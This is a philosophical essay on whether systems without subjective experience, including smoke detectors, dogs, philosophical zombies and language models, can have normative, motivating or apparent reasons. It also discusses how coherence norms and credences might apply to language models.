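# Whether a system without a subjective perspective can have genuine reasons

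## Kinds of reason and senses of perspective

People act and form beliefs for reasons. Someone shuts a window because the room is cold, or concludes that a friend is at home because the friend's car is in the drive. Philosophers have studied such reasons intensively for about sixty years, mostly with human beings in mind. It is less clear whether anything else can have them. Companies give grounds for their decisions, dogs change course when circumstances change, and language models, the programs behind chatbots, write fluent justifications for their answers. Many people suspect that some of these only behave as if they had reasons, because they lack a subjective perspective, a point of view from which anything could count for or against anything. But "reason" and "subjective perspective" each have several meanings, and whether the suspicion is correct can depend on which meanings are used.

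### Four kinds of reason

A woman hears a forecast of rain, believes it, and takes an umbrella to work. The afternoon stays dry. What was her reason for taking the umbrella, and was it a good one?

A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or a belief. The phrase "counts in favour" comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), philosophers tend to hold that only facts can be normative reasons. No rain was coming, so "it will rain" was not a normative reason for the woman to carry an umbrella, however sure of it she was. But the fact that the forecast announced rain may have been a reason, as may the fact that rain was probable given what she knew. Logins argues in *Normative Reasons* that facts about probability can be reasons in their own right, and taking an umbrella is one of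 his examples. Normative reasons can also compete. The nuisance of carrying the umbrella counts against taking it, and what she ought to do depends on how the considerations weigh up.

A *motivating reason* is the consideration for which someone in fact acts or believes, whether or not it is a good one. If asked for her reason, the woman will say that it is going to rain. On this view, her reason concerns the weather and not her own mind. An older view, psychologism, holds that her reason consists of mental states, here her desire to stay dry and her belief that rain is coming. The usual reference for psychologism, now a minority position, is Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Jonathan Dancy objects that people must be able to act for good reasons, and since good reasons are facts about the world, a belief or a desire is the wrong sort of thing to be one.

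Philosophers disagree about whether the woman can have acted for the reason that it would rain, since it did not rain. Some say that a reason has to be true, so what moved her was something she wrongly treated as a reason. Others say that false considerations can be reasons too. Cunningham (2021), in *The matter of motivating reasons*, illustrates the dispute with a traveller who misreads a watch and sprints for a flight that leaves in an hour. Both sides agree about what the traveller believes, what the traveller treats as favouring a sprint, and what causes the sprinting. They seem to differ only over the words "for the reason that". Cunningham thinks, however, that the natural arguments for admitting false reasons bring in a substantive and mistaken picture of rationality. The wider use is still harmless as a mere choice of words, so "motivating reason" here covers false considerations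 too, and the woman's motivating reason was that it would rain.

An *explanatory reason* is anything that explains why something happened, including causes that nobody acted on. The fact that the woman believed the forecast is an explanatory reason for her taking the umbrella, and so, perhaps, is a drenching ten years ago that she has forgotten. In an example from Logins, traffic explains why someone is late, but nobody is late *on the basis of* traffic. In another of his examples, a recruiter picks candidate A and sincerely cites A's skills, although candidate B is just as skilful and an implicit bias against B explains the choice. A's skills, which the recruiter takes to be decisive, arguably don't explain the choice at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action* mentions the broadest use, in which an explanatory reason is anything that features in an explanation,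 so that a flat battery is the reason why a car will not start.

An *apparent reason*, which many writers call a subjective reason, is what would be a normative reason if the world were as the agent takes it to be. The umbrella case is an example, because rain would have counted in favour of taking the umbrella if it had been on its way. On the popular formula, which Wodak (2019) sets out in *An Objectivist's Guide to Subjective Reasons*, a consideration p is a subjective reason for someone to do something if (a) they believe p and (b) p, if true, would be an objective reason for them to do it. Suppose you believe that a snake will strike unless you run, when in fact it will strike only if you run. You have a subjective reason to run, but the facts favour standing still.

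Wodak does not think the formula works, because it gives an odd result when applied to beliefs. If p is true, that fact is about the best possible reason to believe p, so the formula gives anyone who already believes p, on whatever grounds, a subjective reason to believe it. He also doubts that many accounts of this type explain why apparent reasons deserve to be called reasons. Being *believed* to favour an action is not a way of favouring it, much as attempted homicide is not a way of killing. If he is right, showing that a system has apparent reasons leaves open whether it has normative reasons.

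Having evidence is also different from being able to use it. Logins illustrates this with the game show *Let's Make a Deal*. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which has a car behind it. The host must then open another door with a goat behind it, and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three. A contestant who knows the rules but cannot see this has evidence that favours switching, but cannot use the thought that switching is the better bet in deliberation. Logins describes this as a subjective reason that the contestant does not *possess*. It would not count as an apparent reason on the definition given above, because the contestant does not take the odds to favour switching.

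### Three senses of "subjective perspective"

"Subjective perspective" sometimes means felt experience, such as what it is like to smell coffee or have a toothache. Philosophers call this *phenomenal consciousness*. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) concedes that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to it with synonyms and examples. He contrasts it with *access consciousness*, the availability of information for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. He treats speech as the least important of these because he wants to allow for access consciousness in animals that cannot talk.

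Block's argument that access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness are distinct starts from blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when an experimenter presses them to guess whether an X or an O is there, they guess correctly. The information affects the guess, but the patient cannot reason from it. Block then imagines a "super-blindsighter" who has learned to prompt himself to guess, so that he simply finds himself knowing that there is an X, with no visual experience of it. The information about the X would then be access-conscious but not phenomenally conscious. No such patient seems to exist, and Block offers the case only as something conceivable. To illustrate phenomenal consciousness without access, he describes a person deep in conversation who notices at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring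 outside for some time. On his reading, the person heard the drill all along but gained access to the noise only at noon. This example relies on introspection, and a sceptic can reply that there was no experience before the noticing.

"Perspective" can also mean a *standpoint*, the body of information and attitudes from which an agent judges. The woman's standpoint includes the forecast, her trust in it and her wish to stay dry. A meteorologist with newer data would have a different standpoint. The information in a standpoint need not feel like anything to the agent. Access consciousness comes closer to this notion, since an agent judges from information it can use, but a standpoint may also include much that the agent is not currently using.

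The remaining sense of perspective is the ability to represent oneself *as oneself*. PhilPapers' *Self-Consciousness* contrasts this with awareness of something that happens to be oneself. A man watching a security monitor may see that somebody's coat is on fire without realising it is his own. This difference affects how people act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evans on First-Person Thought*, someone who thinks "a weasel is about to attack *me*" is ready to jump aside. The thought "a weasel is about to attack Smith" doesn't have this effect unless the thinker also believes that he is Smith.

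Philosophers disagree about which of these senses of perspective a being can have without the others. Aristotle claimed that a person who perceives anything must also perceive their own existence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness*. The same encyclopedia's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* describes a related modern claim that every experience presents itself, at least tacitly, as mine. On this view, anything that has felt experience, including many animals, has a minimal self-consciousness. This requires much less than the ability to think "I am late", so even if the claim is true, a creature could feel pain without having any thought that contains "I".

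### Five test cases

Abstract claims about perspective are easier to judge against particular cases, and five of them cover most of the ground.

A smoke detector sounds an alarm when particles in its chamber pass a threshold. It has no felt experience, and it has no standpoint either, because it has no attitudes and makes no judgments. Many detectors also chirp when the battery runs low. The chirp tracks a condition of the detector itself, but nothing in the circuit represents the battery as *its own*, so this is a very clear case of registering what merely happens to be oneself.

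A *zombie*, in philosophy, is an imagined being that functions exactly as a human does but has no phenomenal consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* uses a stricter definition, on which zombies match us in every physical respect. Philosophers need that version to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical, but a functional duplicate is enough for questions about reasons. Few people, if any, think that zombies exist, but many think them conceivable. Daniel Dennett thinks that those who do have not imagined a zombie thoroughly enough. A zombie lacks felt experience by definition, but it plainly has a standpoint, since it takes in the same forecasts as a human and uses them in the same way. Block accordingly holds that a computational duplicate of you would share all your access-conscious contents. Self-representation is a harder case, because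 when the zombie says "I love that smell" as the coffee is roasting, philosophers disagree about whether the remark is false, a lie, or no claim at all.

*A company* recalls a faulty kettle after its engineers report a fire risk. Its employees have experiences, but the company has none beyond theirs. It keeps records and adopts policies, and a committee can reach a position that no single member favoured. It is disputed whether this gives the company a standpoint of its own or whether its "standpoint" is shorthand for what its people think and do. It is also disputed whether the company represents itself, since it signs contracts and publishes accounts in its own name, but people write them.

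A dog sees its owner reach for the lead and runs to the door. Hardly anyone now doubts that dogs feel pain and pleasure. A dog also plainly has a modest standpoint, made up of what it perceives, remembers and wants. Philosophers still dispute whether it represents itself as itself, and the answer depends partly on whether the minimal self-consciousness that phenomenologists describe counts as doing so.

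A *language model* is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of writing, then train it further towards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. To produce text, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Many current models write a *chain of thought*, which is intermediate text that comes before the final answer. This text becomes part of the input, so it can influence the answer. Each step also involves a great deal of computation that never appears in words.

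If a user pastes in a weather forecast and asks whether to take an umbrella, a model might answer, "Yes, because rain is likely this afternoon." A different forecast would usually change the answer, so the model has information available to use. Whether it also has attitudes, such as beliefs or desires, is disputed, and so is whether it has a standpoint. Whether it has felt experience is disputed for different reasons, since there is no agreed test for it. The model's fluent use of "I" does little to settle these questions. Smith (2024), in *Supplement to Self-Consciousness*, describes the philosopher Gareth Evans's view that even a person could have an illusion of first-person thought. If someone's introspective information came from one person and their bodily experience from another, their idea of "I" would refer to nobody. Evans was writing about human thinkers, but his point shows that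 using the word fluently may not be enough for first-person thought.

| Case | Felt experience | Standpoint | Representing itself as itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke detector | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Zombie | Absent by definition | Present | Disputed |
| Company | Absent | Disputed | Disputed |
| Dog | Present | Present | Disputed |
| Language model | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

### "Objectivist" and "subjectivist"

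These two labels are confusing because philosophers use them for several unrelated disagreements. One is about whether reasons depend on desire. *Reasons for action* (Wiland 2015) uses "subjectivists" for people who think you have reason to do only what you want. On their view, dancing at a party gives you a reason to go only if you like dancing. Their opponents tie reasons to what is valuable, whether or not you want it.

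Another disagreement is about whether facts outside a person's epistemic reach affect what the person ought to do. Judith Thomson imagined a person who comes home and flips a light switch, which through a freak coincidence burns the neighbour. If all the facts count, the person ought to have left the switch alone. "Perspectivists" hold that only facts within the person's epistemic reach count. Wodak's "objectivism" is a different claim, that subjective reasons reduce to objective ones.

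On an *objectivist account of rationality*, being rational means conforming to norms of logic and coherence that are the same for every thinker. On a *subjectivist account of rationality*, it means responding correctly to the reasons the agent has from its own standpoint. Neither account implies a particular view about desire. For example, someone can think that all reasons come from desires and still hold that the rules of logic apply equally to every thinker.

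### Several questions in one

The word "have" is ambiguous in the question of whether a system without a subjective perspective can have genuine reasons. Logins points out that a woman asleep in a burning building has, in one sense, a reason to leave, even though she does not know about the fire. But she cannot deliberate with that reason, so in another sense she does not possess it, and she is not acting on it.

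A system without a subjective perspective can have explanatory reasons. A smoke detector goes off because somebody burned the toast, and that explanation doesn't require the detector to have a perspective. Apparent reasons depend on how the agent takes the world to be, so by definition they require a standpoint, and the smoke detector has no such reasons. If a standpoint is enough, a zombie has apparent reasons despite its lack of feeling. Normative reasons are less straightforward. If they all come from desires, a thing that wants nothing has none, but an account based on value leaves open whether something could count in favour of what a mindless system does.

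The hardest cases concern motivating reasons, where a system has to act or believe *for* a consideration and not merely in a way that fits it. If this requires felt experience, a dog may qualify, but a philosophical zombie, which has no experience, cannot. If it instead requires a capacity for thoughts like "I am about to get wet", it is doubtful that the dog qualifies, and the zombie has a stronger claim because it functions exactly as a human does.

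## Reasons that apply to things without minds

To act for a reason, an agent has to be sensitive to it in some way. A normative reason seems to require less. A woman asleep in a burning building has a reason to leave, although she doesn't know about the fire. If a reason can apply to someone who is asleep, perhaps one can also apply to something that is never conscious, such as a smoke detector.

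### The standard picture

Philosophers have generally assumed that there can't be normative reasons for a non-agent to do one thing rather than another. Eliot Watkins (2025) calls this the standard picture in *Reasons for Non-Agents*. His 2023 doctoral thesis, *Within 'Reason'*, defines an agent as anything that can do at least rudimentary practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do. This definition excludes kettles and smoke detectors, but it doesn't exclude things merely because they feel nothing. A philosophical zombie reasons just as a human does, so it would presumably count as an agent. Whether a language model counts depends on whether anything it does is practical reasoning.

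One principle supporting the standard picture is that if someone has a normative reason to do something, it must be possible for them to do it for that reason. Sinclair (2016), in *On the Connection between Normative Reasons and the Possibility of Acting*, traces this principle to Bernard Williams. Asarnow (2016), in *Rational Internalism*, calls it the Internalism Requirement and finds it intuitive, but points out that it has little definite content until somebody explains "possible". On the usual interpretation, a person can act for a reason only if they have some desire or similar attitude in favour of the action, or would have one if they were better informed and thinking clearly. A smoke detector has no such attitudes, so no reason could apply to it.

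The principle is controversial even for people. Many philosophers think morality gave the emperor Caligula reasons to be less cruel, however little he cared about it. In an example from Mark Schroeder, Nate loves successful surprise parties and hates all other parties, and his friends are hiding in his living room. Their being there is a reason for him to go home, but the reason would disappear if he found out about it, because the party would no longer be a surprise. A defender can reply that Nate could still go home because a trusted friend told him he had good reason to, which is close to acting for the reason itself. Hille Paakkunainen defends a related principle that ties reasons to deliberation, but accepts that it is far from obvious why the two should be tied.

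Nate and Caligula can at least reason. Watkins's examples are things that cannot.

### Smoke detectors and flytraps

Watkins claims that there are reasons for smoke detectors to sound when exposed to smoke, and for Venus flytraps to close around their prey when something stimulates them. His case against the standard picture is short:

1. There is a normative reason for a smoke detector to sound when smoke reaches it.
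2. A smoke detector cannot do even rudimentary practical reasoning, so it is not an agent.
3. Therefore there are normative reasons for some things that are not agents.

The same argument applies to the flytrap. The conclusion follows from the premises, and hardly anyone would dispute the second premise for the detector, so whether the argument succeeds depends almost entirely on the first.

Ordinary speech gives weak support to the idea that reasons can apply to things without minds. People say that a smoke detector with a dead battery should have gone off in a smoky hallway, but they also say that a kettle "wants" descaling. A better argument is that the detector's situation resembles an agent's in some respects. Considerations can conflict. Smoke favours sounding the alarm, but if the "smoke" is steam from the shower, an alarm would get people out of bed for nothing. And the smoke seems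 to favour an alarm whether or not the detector responds, just as a fire gives a sleeping woman a reason to leave whether or not she wakes.

Watkins's wider theory of the word "reason" also makes the first premise easier to accept. Philosophers usually use "reason" as a count noun, as in "there is a reason for you to go". English also has a mass use, "there is some reason for you to go", in which "reason" works more like "water" than like "chair". Watkins discusses both uses in *“Reason” En Masse* (2025). In his thesis he argues that the mass use is fundamental, and that what we ought to do depends on how much reason there is to do it. It sounds natural enough to say that there is more reason for the detector to sound in thick smoke than in a wisp of steam, but the grammar cannot establish that there is *any* reason, in the normative sense, for a detector to do something.

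### Trouble for the Reasoning View

If the first premise is true, it causes trouble for a popular theory of what normative reasons are. Logins devotes a chapter of *Normative Reasons*, *The Reasoning View*, to this theory, which explains normative reasons in terms of good reasoning. It starts from the idea that people mainly use reasons as premises. Because people also reason badly, the theory requires the reasoning to be good. Roughly, a fact is a normative reason for you to do something if you could reason well from it towards doing it. For example, someone might reason, "It's likely to rain, and an umbrella would keep me dry, so I'll take one." If that is good reasoning, the likelihood of rain is a reason to take the umbrella.

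Kieran Setiya and Jonathan Way have recently defended the Reasoning View. Asarnow favours it because it connects normative reasons with motivating ones. When a person acts for a reason, the reason makes sense of what they did, and this is easier to explain if reasons are by nature things to reason from. The view also allows for reasons that do not depend on desire, since good reasoning can start from beliefs about what is valuable as well as from what the reasoner wants.

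On the Reasoning View, a reason for a thing to act has to be a premise in that thing's own good reasoning. A smoke detector does not reason from premises, so on this view there can be no reason for it to sound. A defender of the view therefore has to reject Watkins's first premise or change the theory. Watkins concludes more generally that we must not analyse reasons by appealing to capacities that only agents have.

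Schmidt (2020), in *Where reasons and reasoning come apart*, objects to the Reasoning View with cases in which the premises of good reasoning towards a response are not reasons for that response. Watkins's cases are supposed to involve the reverse, reasons that are not premises of the thing's reasoning, so the view could survive one objection and fail because of the other.

Defenders of the theory that explains reasons in terms of good reasoning might adapt it to a smoke detector in a few ways. They could say that the reasoning may be somebody else's. An engineer can reason well from "there is smoke in the hall" to "the detector should sound". But this reasoning ends in the engineer's belief about the detector, so it seems to show only that the smoke is a reason for *the engineer* to believe something. Alternatively, they could ask what the detector would conclude if it could reason. This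 is hard to make sense of, because a detector that could deliberate would be a very different object, perhaps with an interest in saving its battery, and its reasons need not be those of the actual detector. Or they could limit the theory to agents and account for the detector's reasons in some other way, but then they would have to explain why both deserve to be called reasons.

Theories that analyse reasons in terms of value, or that say reasons cannot be analysed, are in less danger. Their proponents don't have to say that whatever has a reason must be able to reason, although many of them may believe it. Constitutivists are in more danger because they explain norms by features that are essential to being an agent, and they cannot explain a smoke detector's reasons that way. They already face a related objection. Critics ask whether there is any reason to be an agent rather than a "shmagent",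 an imaginary being that lacks the essential features of agency but is otherwise as much like an agent as possible. Leffler (2019) notes in *New Shmagency Worries* that most constitutivists have argued that the essential features are inescapable. That may be true of people, but not of a smoke detector, which never had those features.

### Do the reasons belong to the users?

Watkins's paper seems to have no published replies yet, but one predictable objection is that the reasons belong to the people who live in the house. They have reason to buy a detector, test it and change the battery. On this view, "there is a reason for the detector to sound" is just shorthand for a claim about what they have reason to want.

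This objection is plausible for the detector, which has nothing at stake in the fire. If the house were empty and due for demolition, it is hard to see what would favour an alarm. But a reason can come from one person's interests and apply to someone else, as when a neighbour who sees the flames has a reason to shout because the family is in danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Nagel's early account of reasons implies that if someone can promote the relevant outcome, there is reason for them to do so. Nagel was writing about persons, and on the standard picture the claim applies only to them. Watkins's opponents need to explain why the family's danger can give a reason to the neighbour but not to the detector. If they answer that the neighbour can reason, they assume what Watkins denies.

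The flytrap is a bigger problem for this objection because it has no users. A flytrap snaps shut when an insect brushes its trigger hairs, usually twice in quick succession. It wastes energy if it closes on a raindrop, and it gets no insects if it never closes. So if there is a reason for it to close, the reason presumably comes from what is good for the plant. Someone could accept this and say that only things with a good of their own can have reasons. That would exclude the detector, but it would also require giving up the standard picture, since a plant would have reasons without being able to reason.

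A defender of the standard picture might reply that plants have minds. *Plant Minds*, a discussion on the Brains blog, includes an argument that they do. Many of an organism's responses register the significance of things around it in ways that guide its behaviour and help it stay alive, so it plausibly perceives and, in that respect, has a mind. If so, the flytrap isn't a mindless thing with reasons. But perceiving a fly is a long way from practical reasoning, so the flytrap could still be a counterexample to the standard picture.

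### Is it only a matter of working properly?

Another objection is that "should" here refers only to good functioning. A detector that doesn't respond to smoke is a bad detector, much as a heart that doesn't pump is a bad heart. We can say this without thinking that anything counts in favour of what the heart does.

This objection seems to me more serious, because functions can be pointless or horrible. The timer on a terrorist's bomb should set it off at noon, in the sense that a timer that fails to do so is defective. But it seems more natural to say that there is no reason for the bomb to go off than that there is a small reason, heavily outweighed by the danger to human life. If so, having a function is not enough to give a thing reasons.

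Perhaps the detector has a reason because its function is also valuable. Value alone is not enough. It would be very good if a boulder rolling towards a hiker stopped, yet few people would say that there is a reason for the boulder to stop. Someone who believes that non-agents can have reasons could say that a thing has a reason to do something when doing it is part of how the thing works and would also do some good. This rule sorts the examples correctly, but it looks a little as if it was designed to fit them. Forcehimes (2025) raises a related challenge about reasonableness. A theory should identify the things we can assess as reasonable or unreasonable, and also explain *why* the features it picks out make them assessable. On the standard picture, the answer to the corresponding question about reasons is that reasons are for reasoning with, and anyone who rejects that answer needs another.

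Someone could call sounding the *fitting* response to smoke without saying that the alarm has a reason to sound. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), a paper about moral agents trained by reward, treats fittingness and reasons as separate classes of normative notion, but it applies fittingness in the first instance to the responses of agents. So anyone who calls an alarm's response fitting, and means more than that the alarm is working properly, still has to explain how a norm can apply to a mindless device.

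### Is "reason" just a word for a cause?

Watkins's examples may also rely on an ambiguity in the word "reason". Smoke is the reason why the detector sounded, but perhaps only in the sense that it set off the alarm. If so, the examples involve only explanatory reasons, which everyone agrees that mindless things have.

The easiest objection to answer is that smoke is a reason for an alarm to sound only in the sense that it causes the alarm to sound. Suppose a spider crawls into a smoke detector and sets it off. The spider explains why the alarm sounded, but it isn't a reason *for* the alarm to sound. Now suppose that a hall is full of smoke and the detector's battery is dead. The alarm doesn't sound, yet the smoke still seems to be a reason for it to sound. So when we call the smoke a reason, we can't simply be saying what caused the alarm.

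*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* draws on the philosopher Whiting's list of the roles that reasons play. One role is to explain why a person *ought* to do something, which is different from explaining why they did it. The smoke might play this role for the detector by explaining why it ought to sound. But whether that makes the smoke a normative reason depends on what "ought" means here. If it means only that a working detector would sound, the objection about good functioning applies again.

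### Having a reason without acting for it

If Watkins is right, a system could have reasons that apply to it while never acting for any of them. Whiting also lists guidance as a role of reasons, as when one person points out a reason to another or a reason figures in someone's reasoning. A smoke detector cannot take such guidance. When it works, the smoke both favours the alarm and causes it, so the same fact is a normative reason and an explanatory one. But if acting for a reason takes more than a cause that happens to be a good reason, the detector does not sound *for* the reason that there is smoke.

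The same could be true of a language model. Suppose a parent asks a model which medicine to give a small child, and one of the options is dangerous at that age. The danger might be a reason for the model to warn against that option, whether or not the model believes or wants anything. If we accept reasons for non-agents, this is fairly unremarkable, because something similar is true of the smoke detector.

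It also means that an argument against AI agency need not be an argument against there being reasons for AI systems to do things. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) distinguishes between systems that norms govern and systems that we merely evaluate against norms, and argues that norms cannot govern AI systems based on optimisation. Watkins could accept this and still say there are reasons for such a system to give one answer rather than another.

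## Rationality as conformity to logical norms

There may be reasons for a smoke detector to sound, but nobody would call a silent one irrational, because rationality concerns how a thinker's attitudes fit together and a detector has no attitudes. If being rational only requires conforming to norms of logic and coherence, as the objectivist account holds, it is hard to see why a system would need felt experience to be rational.

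The account has several strengths. A barrister can find a contradiction in a witness's statement without knowing anything about the witness. Two contradictory claims can't both be true, so anyone who believes both believes something false. The account also separates irrationality from bad luck. The woman who carried an umbrella on a dry day was wrong about the weather, but her attitudes were consistent. If she believed it would rain, intended to stay dry, and believed that only an umbrella would keep her dry, but didn't intend to take one, she would be making a different kind of mistake, which we could identify without checking the weather.

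### The main requirements

Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, takes exact statements of two coherence requirements, those on inference and on means and ends, from the philosopher Benjamin Kiesewetter. With consistency and probability added, the main requirements are these:

- Consistency: anyone who believes both p and not-p is irrational.
- Closure under plain inference: anyone who believes p, believes that if p then q, and does not believe q is irrational.
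- Means and ends: anyone who intends to do one thing, believes that doing another is a necessary means to it, and does not intend to do the other is irrational.
- Probabilistic coherence: a thinker's *credences*, or degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, must obey the axioms of probability. For example, credences in p and in not-p must add up to 1.

The rule about inference is too strict, because any belief has endless trivial consequences that nobody bothers to believe. Philosophers often restrict the rule to consequences that matter to a question the thinker is considering.

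Philosophers also disagree about the *scope* of such requirements. Suppose a man intends to poison his neighbour and believes that he can't do it without buying arsenic, but doesn't intend to buy any. On the narrow-scope reading, given his plan and his belief, rationality requires him to intend to buy arsenic. On the wide-scope reading, rationality requires only that *if* he has the plan and the belief, he also intends to buy arsenic. He can meet this requirement by intending to buy arsenic, dropping the plan, or ceasing to believe that he needs arsenic.

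The wide-scope reading avoids the unwelcome result that rationality requires a would-be murderer to go to the shop. But it treats all three ways of satisfying the requirement as equally good. If the man persuades himself that sugar will do because he can't be bothered to go to the shop, he satisfies the requirement by wishful thinking. Kiesewetter's wording is neutral here, because it specifies which combination of attitudes is irrational but not which attitude the man must give up.

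### A sure loss

One traditional argument that credences should obey the axioms of probability uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that someone's credences commit them to accepting and that together lose money whatever happens. The argument assumes that credences fix fair prices, so that someone with credence q in a claim should be willing to pay up to q for a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false (Filbry, Melo and Gal, *From Prompts to Posteriors*, 2026).

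Suppose Priya has credence 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.5 that it won't. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on each at the price she thinks fair.

| | Ticket on rain (price 0.7) | Ticket on no rain (price 0.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| It stays dry | −0.7 | +0.5 | −0.2 |

If someone's credences in two outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, add up to 1.2, a bookmaker can sell her a ticket on each outcome at prices she considers fair and be sure to profit. When a winning ticket pays £100, she spends £120 and gets back £100, so she loses £20 whichever outcome happens. If her credences had added up to less than 1, the bookmaker could have guaranteed her a loss by buying the tickets from her instead. Filbry and colleagues note that a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, is possible exactly when someone's credences violate an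 axiom of probability.

Priya could refuse to bet, and losing money isn't obviously a fault in someone's beliefs. The usual reply is that the bets only reveal a fault that was already there, since Priya values a pair of tickets at 1.2 when it is certain to be worth 1. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument by the philosopher James Joyce that doesn't involve money. It uses the *Brier score* to measure how far credences are from the truth. The score counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, then adds up the squared differences between each credence and the claim's value. A lower score is better.

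If it rains, Priya scores 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34. If it stays dry, she scores 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, which add up to 1, score 0.32 if it rains and 0.72 if it doesn't, so they are closer to the truth either way. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the axioms, there are others that obey them and score better whatever the world is like.

Experience plays no part in the requirements or in the arguments for them. A zombie with Priya's credences would lose the same £20 and get the same Brier scores. But the requirements do presuppose that the thinker has beliefs, credences and intentions.

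### Which systems do the norms apply to?

A toaster is neither rational nor irrational, because standards of rationality don't apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues call such things *arational*. A person with contradictory beliefs is *irrational*, because they fail to meet standards that do apply to them. When a language model contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which word fits. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, say that models look irrational because people judge them by measures that differ from the goals the models were trained on. Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, compare the puzzle to one social scientists face when people in another culture behave strangely. They recommend using the pragmatic methods of social science to decide when behaviour is irrational and when a non-rational explanation is better.

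Hofweber and colleagues think the answer depends on how developers trained the model. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, which is disputed. But not every representation is a belief, and truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs. You make no mistake by imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you are not, but you do if you believe it.

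The internal states of a model that has only learned to predict text are judged by a different standard, which is whether they help to predict the next token. By that standard, it doesn't matter if the model's picture of the world is false, as long as it predicts text better. So on this argument such a model has no beliefs, even if it contains a detailed model of the world. It is also unclear why we should expect it to be coherent. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, but the model learns from text that is full of them, and it has to reproduce them to predict well.

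Further training can change this. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the people who rate a model's answers reward truthfulness, the model's states acquire the function of being true as well as predicting text. The states can then be beliefs, and the requirements of logical and probabilistic coherence apply to them. Connecting the model to its surroundings through a camera might have the same effect, as might training it on text that developers chose *because* it was true, but not on text that merely happened to be true.

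The argument is ingenious, but it relies heavily on the idea of a function. Its proponents admit that raters reward what they *believe* to be true, which may not be close enough to truth. A truth-related function may also not be enough for belief. A fuel gauge is supposed to match the level in the tank, and it is defective if it doesn't, yet nobody thinks the gauge believes the tank is half full. So something else must distinguish a belief from a reading, and the training argument includes no account of what that is. It might be the way beliefs combine with each other and with goals to guide behaviour, which would give a language model a better claim to having beliefs than a gauge has.

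Even if coherence norms apply to a model, it is difficult to test whether the model meets them. A model trained first on incoherent text and then to be truthful is under two conflicting demands, so when it contradicts itself, it may be failing to be coherent or correctly imitating the text it learned from. In related work, Hofweber's group trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose coherence they could control. The model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was, which the group takes as evidence that rational norms have some effect on models. But the probabilities of a model that only predicts text would presumably track it too.

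### From word probabilities to credences

Probabilistic coherence raises a further problem, because a language model assigns probabilities to tokens, whereas credences concern whole claims. Hofweber and colleagues propose connecting the two by asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and looking at how much probability it assigns to an affirmative answer. They call this the *Minimal Assent Connection*.

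The probability of the word "yes" alone would be too low, because a model can also agree by saying "sure" or "indeed". So they add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, which gives the assent probability, as(p). In the same way, the probabilities of all the ways of disagreeing give the dissent probability, ds(p). Some probability also goes to replies that avoid the question, such as "I cannot discuss this", and the formula leaves these out:

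cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model is asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia and gives a probability of 0.60 to "yes", 0.12 to other ways of agreeing, 0.08 to all ways of disagreeing, and 0.20 to everything else. The total for agreeing, as(p), is 0.72 and the total for disagreeing, ds(p), is 0.08, so the model's credence is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9. If the same calculation gives 0.2 when the model is asked whether Canberra is *not* the capital, the two credences add up to 1.1. The model is then incoherent, and a bookmaker could take 0.1 per unit staked from it. The definition is deliberately designed to allow this, because if it guaranteed that the credences added up to 1, it could never show that a model was incoherent.

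Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, doubt that such numbers correspond to anything. They consider a formula of the same form and reject it for two reasons. One is that it has no good way to handle hedged answers. "Probably" and "unlikely" express attitudes to a claim just as "yes" and "no" do, so leaving them out seems arbitrary. But there is no obvious way to combine, say, a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into a single credence.

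Hofweber and colleagues leave some hedges out because they think how strongly a model believes something is separate from whether it words its confidence appropriately. But the formula can still give strange results. If a model gives 90% to "probably", 9% to "yes" and 1% to "no", its credence comes out as 0.9, based only on the 10% that went to "yes" and "no".

Keeling and Street's other reason is that the probabilities change with the wording. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" mean the same thing, but a model may give "yes" different probabilities, and it is unclear which one is its credence. This worry is less decisive than it looks, because people's answers also shift with wording and we don't conclude that people have no degrees of belief. With people, though, we can also look at what they bet on, plan for and worry about.

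Other methods also have problems. Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, but software picks each token partly at random, so the same model may report 75% one time and 90% the next. They can also ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers, but the spread depends partly on settings that the user chooses, such as *temperature*, which controls how often less likely tokens appear. Keeling and Street think suitable settings would remove this distortion, but they still see no explanation of why the spread of answers should reveal a credence.

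Keeling and Street call it plausible but unproven that language models have credences, or degrees of belief. Researchers can train a small separate network on a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence the model is processing is true. This suggests that the model holds information about truth, but it doesn't show that the model holds that information as a degree of belief.

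### How coherent are language models?

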